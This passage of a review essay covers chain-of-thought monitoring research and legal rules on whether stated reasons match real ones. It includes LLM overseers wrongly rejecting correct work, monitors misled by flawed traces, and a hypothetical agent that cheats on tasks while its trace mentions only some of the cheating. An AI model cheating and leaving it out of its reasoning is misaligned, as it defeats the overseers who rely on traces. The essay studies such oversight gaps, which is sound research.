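The rates for the two frontier models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed little. With unlabelled reviews, they rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, which could be chance. Both models still rejected a lot of correct work, with or without a trace.

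When reviews were unlabelled, about 60% of the overseer's false rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared when the reviews were labelled. In many of the remaining false rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. The overseer's confidence was little help in finding these mistakes, since Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

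Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the traces' claims of checking rather than their length, partly because the longest trace did not always cause the most rejections. That is weak evidence when the rates being compared are 98% and 96%. A long trace that made no claims about checking would be a better test.

The review that exposed the error was always on screen, so the experiment shows that these models did not let a false claim of checking override evidence in front of them. It doesn't show what they would do if the excerpts left out the $80 meal and they had only the trace's claim about price. An overseer who has only the agent's log is closer to that position, and readers of altered logs missed many of the changes.

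### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate tests

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li and colleagues) presents one case in which a monitor failed despite some evidence of coupling and another in which a monitor succeeded without it.

In the first case, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Li and colleagues used a probe to find a direction in the model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, then removed it. The model's verdict changed on 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that what the trace describes has some connection to the computation behind the answer.

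A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, but its accuracy was only 0.42, below the 0.53 it would have scored by grading every analysis as correct. In one analysis, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters hidden in text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this claim, which is false because the functions involved all stop at the first null character. Even a trace that faithfully reflected this mistaken reasoning would mislead a monitor who didn't know how the functions work.

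The jury would probably score higher on ordinary cases, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many test cases that the monitor found difficult. When they asked only whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 0.66 against the same baseline, a gap that could be due to chance. But a human expert with the same materials agreed with the human grades much more closely than the jury did, so the materials contained enough information for the jury to do better.

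The second case used the cue test. A prompt claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer, and a GPT-5.4 monitor had to say whether this had swayed the model. The monitor was right all 22 times, but it had the answer key, and every swayed model had given the professor's answer while every other model had given the correct one. A rule that looked only at the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22 without reading any traces. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the professor's influence inside the model failed, though the mechanism may be spread out or the methods may have been too crude.

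The second case is stronger than the first, because a monitor's success can't be evidence of coupling if the monitor would have succeeded without the trace. The first case depends on weak evidence of coupling, but the null-character example shows how a monitor could fail for reasons unrelated to coupling.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight attach a licensing statement. It names the property claimed, the artifact examined and its access tier, which is the artifact's place in the paper's four-level ranking from internal activity to the explanation that users see. It then lists each link that the claim depends on. Their example is a university that wants to use DeepSeek-14B as a tutor and worries that it defers to authority:

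| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the trace | Tested, unsupported | 73% of traces mention the professor, but no test tied these mentions to the computation |
| From the trace to the answer | Assumed | Nobody edited the traces to see whether the answers changed |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict | Tested, supported | The monitor was right in 22 of 22 cases |

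On this evidence, the university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It may treat the answers as based on the traces only provisionally, until someone tests whether they are. It should not show students a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. The status "supported" in the last row doesn't mean that the trace helped, since the full version of the statement records that the answer alone was enough.

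### The case for monitoring imperfect traces

A monitor can be useful even if many traces leave out the behavior it is meant to detect. In a fictional example, an agent cheats on 50 of 1,000 tasks, and its trace mentions the cheating in 20 of those cases and never mentions cheating otherwise. A monitor that reads the traces will catch 20 cases that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, with no false alarms. But it would be a mistake to treat the other 980 tasks as safe, because 30 of them also involve cheating. A clean trace lowers the probability of cheating only from 5% to about 3%.

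*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing laboratories, calls trace monitoring a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety. One reason for optimism is the earlier finding by Dhoot and colleagues that models usually showed their working when a cue took effort to follow.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured two things a monitor needs from a trace, legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). A language model gave high scores on both to traces from several frontier models working on hard problems. But a trace can have full coverage and still leave out a cause. In the earlier shop example, a trace that wrongly subtracts £10 contains everything a reader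 needs to arrive at £100, but doesn't mention the professor whose opinion led to the error. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a way for developers to notice when a design change makes traces harder to monitor, and add that models that try to evade monitors need separate tests.

One such change is in how a model generates text. DiffusionGemma refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one word after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested the model and found it about as monitorable as an ordinary Gemma model, although generating text this way could have hidden some of its reasoning.

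### What readers of a summary lose

Developers of leading commercial models often don't give customers the raw traces that these measurements use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens, but not the reasoning itself. A customer can therefore see that a model wrote 10,000 tokens before refusing a loan, but has to rely on the summary to learn what the reasoning was.

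In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), hidden reasoning from Claude models was about five times as long as its summaries. On competition mathematics problems, 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it. If a summary puts the derivation first, readers lose a sign that the model may have settled on the answer early. A summary could also leave out a passing mention of a postcode.

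The evidence on how much this matters to readers is limited. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged 56.2% of answers correctly with a summary and 60.4% with the full trace, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and the participants were judging whether an answer was right, not looking for a hidden influence on it.

A shorter account can even help some overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the five models together rejected 50% of correct recommendations when they saw the four-step trace and unlabelled reviews, compared with 60% when they saw longer traces. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarizing the trace for overseers prone to false alarms. This is reasonable when the overseer can check the work against other evidence, such as the restaurant reviews in this study. But a monitor looking for signs of cheating may have only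 the trace, and a summary could leave out the one sentence that reveals the cheating.

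## Court cases and legal rules on stated reasons and records

Long before AI, courts heard claims from people affected by a decision that the reason an agency, employer or bank gave for it was not the real one. Judges can't rerun a human decision with one detail changed, so they rely on records, the order of events and comparisons with similar cases.

### Reasons fixed at the time of the decision

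In the United States, a court can uphold a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. This rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), usually called *SEC v. Chenery*. A company's managers had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering a plan to reorganize the company. The Commission ordered them to surrender this stock at cost plus interest, although other holders could convert theirs into stock of the new company. The Commission based the order on principles of fairness that courts had established, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support it. The Commission might have been able to justify the order on other grounds, but the Court would not uphold it on grounds the Commission had not used.

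The Chenery rule stops an agency's lawyers from inventing a better reason once the case reaches court. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts treat other institutions more leniently. Courts regularly uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated, and an appeal court can affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons.

When the case went back, the Commission reached the same result but gave a new reason, that letting managers profit from such purchases would be inconsistent with the standards in the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The Commission may have reconsidered the question honestly, or it may have kept its conclusion and looked for a reason that would survive review. The second order could have read the same either way. *Chenery* therefore governs when an agency has to state its reason, but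 doesn't establish that the reason influenced the decision.

### A genuine letter that the decision-maker had asked for

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a reason that the agency had given when it made its decision. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court found this rationale reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived.

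The order of events showed that the citizenship question did not originate with the Justice Department. The government's first record of the decision included a Justice Department letter requesting the question, which was consistent with the stated reason. The government then added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge ordered the government to produce the rest of the record. Courthouse News reports that the judge found Ross had been looking into the question long before the Justice Department showed any interest. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman that Census Citizenship Question Was Added* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that Commerce had gone "to great lengths to elicit the request" from the Justice Department or any other willing agency.

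This resembles a post-rationalized citation. Ross wanted the question before he found the letter. The letter was real and supported the decision, so anyone who checked only those two things would have found no problem.

Roberts noted that courts rarely review such an extensive record. He also noted that agencies often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, but here the contrived reason was the only one Commerce had given. From the first record alone, the judges could not have distinguished Ross's decision from an honest response to the letter.

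### Pretext and comparable people

In discrimination law, a pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) set out a three-step test for employment cases. A rejected applicant first presents facts that suggest discrimination, for example that they were qualified and the employer kept looking for someone else. The employer then gives a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant can try to show that it is a pretext.

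The company said it did not rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic, because he had taken part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. He had taken part, so checking that fact would not have settled the case. The Supreme Court considered it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious.

In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), a case about jury selection, the Court considered several kinds of evidence. Georgia prosecutors had removed all four Black people who remained in the pool for a murder trial. They said they removed one of them, Marilyn Garrett, partly because of her divorce and her age, 34. Yet they had accepted three of the four divorced white candidates and eight white candidates under 36. Their main reason for removing another Black candidate had changed over time, which the Court also treated as a sign of pretext.

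The prosecutors told the trial judge that they had decided to remove Garrett at the last minute. Years later, the defendant obtained their notes through a public records request and found her on a list headed "definite NO's". The notes were good evidence partly because the prosecutors had not written them for a judge to read.

Proving that a stated reason is false does not prove what the real reason was. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge rejected an employer's reasons for dismissing a Black officer, but thought personal hostility rather than race might explain the dismissal. The Supreme Court held that a court may infer discrimination from a false reason but does not have to.

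### How these tests compare with experiments

A comparator serves roughly the same purpose as changing one detail in a prompt. If a company rehired a white worker after a similar offence, that suggests it would have rehired Green had he been white. But the two workers may also differ in skill, seniority or who interviewed them, whereas an experimenter can keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

When a model makes the decision, a court could order an experiment on the model. For example, an expert could resubmit a refused loan application with a different postcode and see whether the bank's model approves it. The expert would need the same version of the model with the same settings, and a second refusal would not prove that the postcode had played no part.

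Shifting explanations are weaker evidence against a language model than against a person. An employer who remembers why they dismissed someone should give roughly the same reason each time, but a language model's explanations can vary between runs by chance. Consistent explanations don't prove much either, since Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe adding the way schools teach every time and still be wrong about how it adds.

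A record made at the time of a decision limits what people can invent later, but it can't show that the stated reason influenced the decision. If a bank's model wrote "debts too high" a second before refusing a loan, the timestamp would show that the bank's lawyers didn't make up the reason afterward, but the model could still have refused the loan for a different reason.

English administrative law depends less on stated reasons. Cobbe and colleagues explain that there is no general duty to give reasons and courts mostly examine whether the decision-maker followed a proper process. For example, the decision-maker must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. For an automated decision, a court could check what data went into the model without needing an explanation of how the model works. The court could learn that the model had received a postcode, for instance, but not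 whether the postcode changed the result.

### Reasons for refusing credit

When American lenders refuse credit, the reasons they give must match how they made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender also can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A bank that refused someone because of their ZIP code would break the rule by blaming their debts, even if the debts were high.

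The commentary also suggests how to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. A fictional example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
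| Postcode | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Debts | 25 | 32 | 7 |
| Time in current job | 28 | 26 | None |

The postcode comes first because it lowered the applicant's score the most. Ranking factors this way works well for a system that simply adds up points. In a more complex model, the effect of a postcode may depend on the applicant's debts, so there may be no single number to report. The lender could use the Shapley value to divide the score among the factors, but the result would depend on which applicants it used for comparison.

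The rule requires the stated reasons to be linked to the decision, but the applicant receives them without the calculation, so only someone with access to the lender's system can check the link.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on how this duty applies to algorithms. In 2022, it stated that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if that reason doesn't describe what happened. Circulars are only guidance, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. A lender's duty comes from the statute, the regulation and the official commentary, so it does not depend on the circulars.

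### Procedures that organisations keep apart from the work

The cases so far involve people accused of hiding their real reasons, but research on organisations suggests that records can also become separated from the work without anyone intending to deceive. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, even when the procedures don't suit the work. To keep the outsiders' approval and still get the work done, these organisations practise what is called decoupling: they let the work depart from the formal procedures and avoid inspecting it too closely.

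Power (1997) argued in *The Audit Society* that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system for controlling its work instead of checking the work itself. The organisation then puts effort into producing records that an auditor can check. Many audits of model cards have the same weakness.

Meyer and Rowan's paper was mainly theoretical, but later research found examples of what it described. Westphal and Zajac (1994) studied large American companies that had adopted plans tying chief executives' pay to long-term performance, and found that many made little or no use of the plans. Such studies are difficult because the researcher needs evidence of what the organisation did as well as its formal policy.

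Decoupling isn't inevitable. Hallett (2010) studied an American elementary school where teachers had long worked with little supervision, until a new principal began enforcing the official rules. The rules then governed the teachers' work, and the change badly unsettled them. Critics have questioned how far Power's argument, which drew heavily on Britain, applies elsewhere.

Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish policies that an organisation does not carry out from policies that it carries out but that do little to achieve its stated goal. An AI developer might likewise describe safety tests it never ran, or run every test carefully and release the model whatever the results. An inspector who came to watch the tests would discover only the first problem.

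### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has come closest to requiring causal coupling. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

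The Austrian court wanted to know whether she was entitled to enough information to check the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as the CJEU's adviser on the case, Richard de la Tour (2024) describes a proposal from an expert appointed by the Austrian court. The agency would disclose its formula, along with at least 25 comparable profiles produced with the same rule at about the same time. This would have tested the explanation, because if the disclosed formula did not reproduce the other people's scores, it could not be the one the agency had used.

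The CJEU did not require this. It held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had arrived at the unfavourable profile and why that differed from the result it had sent her. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula alone is not enough. The CJEU added that, for this kind of profiling, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

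A statement of this kind is useful because someone with access to the system can test it, but it can also be selective. If either lower debts or a different postcode would have reversed a refusal, a bank could truthfully mention only the debts. The ruling does not specify which changes a company must report.

A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR (2025)* calls this a first step, since consumers still have no right to obtain such information directly. They have a right to the real explanation, but may have to rely on the regulator or court to confirm that they received it.

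### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for these systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table covers the provisions most relevant to explanations and records.

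| Article | What it requires | Does it require a link to a particular decision? | Applies to Annex III uses from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation showing that the system meets the act's requirements | No, it describes the system in general | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | Automatic logging of events | Not explicitly; a log can record a decision without showing what caused it | 2 December 2027 |
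| 13 | Information that helps deployers understand and use the system | No | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and guard against relying on it too much | No, though a good overseer may ask for one | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, but not explicitly to how the system produced its output | 2 August 2026 |

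For systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as certain medical devices, Articles 11 to 14 apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 86 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) gives people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. The deployer must provide the explanation, so an applicant refused by a bank would ask the bank, not the company that built the model. Mahale argues that the bank must explain how the model's output entered the decision but not how the model produced that output. Article 86 has no wording like the CJEU's phrase "actually applied".

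*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must let people recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision, which includes disclosing the specific data used. This would help an applicant refused because of their postcode, but the argument is a campaigning group's interpretation, not a ruling.

Article 86 may also cover few decisions so far. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the amended Article 111 applies the act to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this means a bank using an existing credit model does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is also postponed. Mahale nevertheless treats the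 right as already in force, and a court may need to settle the question.

Many refused applicants can use the GDPR instead. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Article 86 therefore matters most when a person makes the decision with help from an AI system.

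The logging duty leaves providers a lot of discretion. Mahale points out that Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so credit models have no prescribed minimum. The European Commission asked standards bodies to fill in the details, but told them only to cover the elements in Article 12. A draft standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026 and may be more specific.

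Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but they and deployers need to keep logs for only six months, unless other rules require longer. If an applicant challenges a refusal after seven months, the record of their own case may be gone even though the general description of the model still exists.
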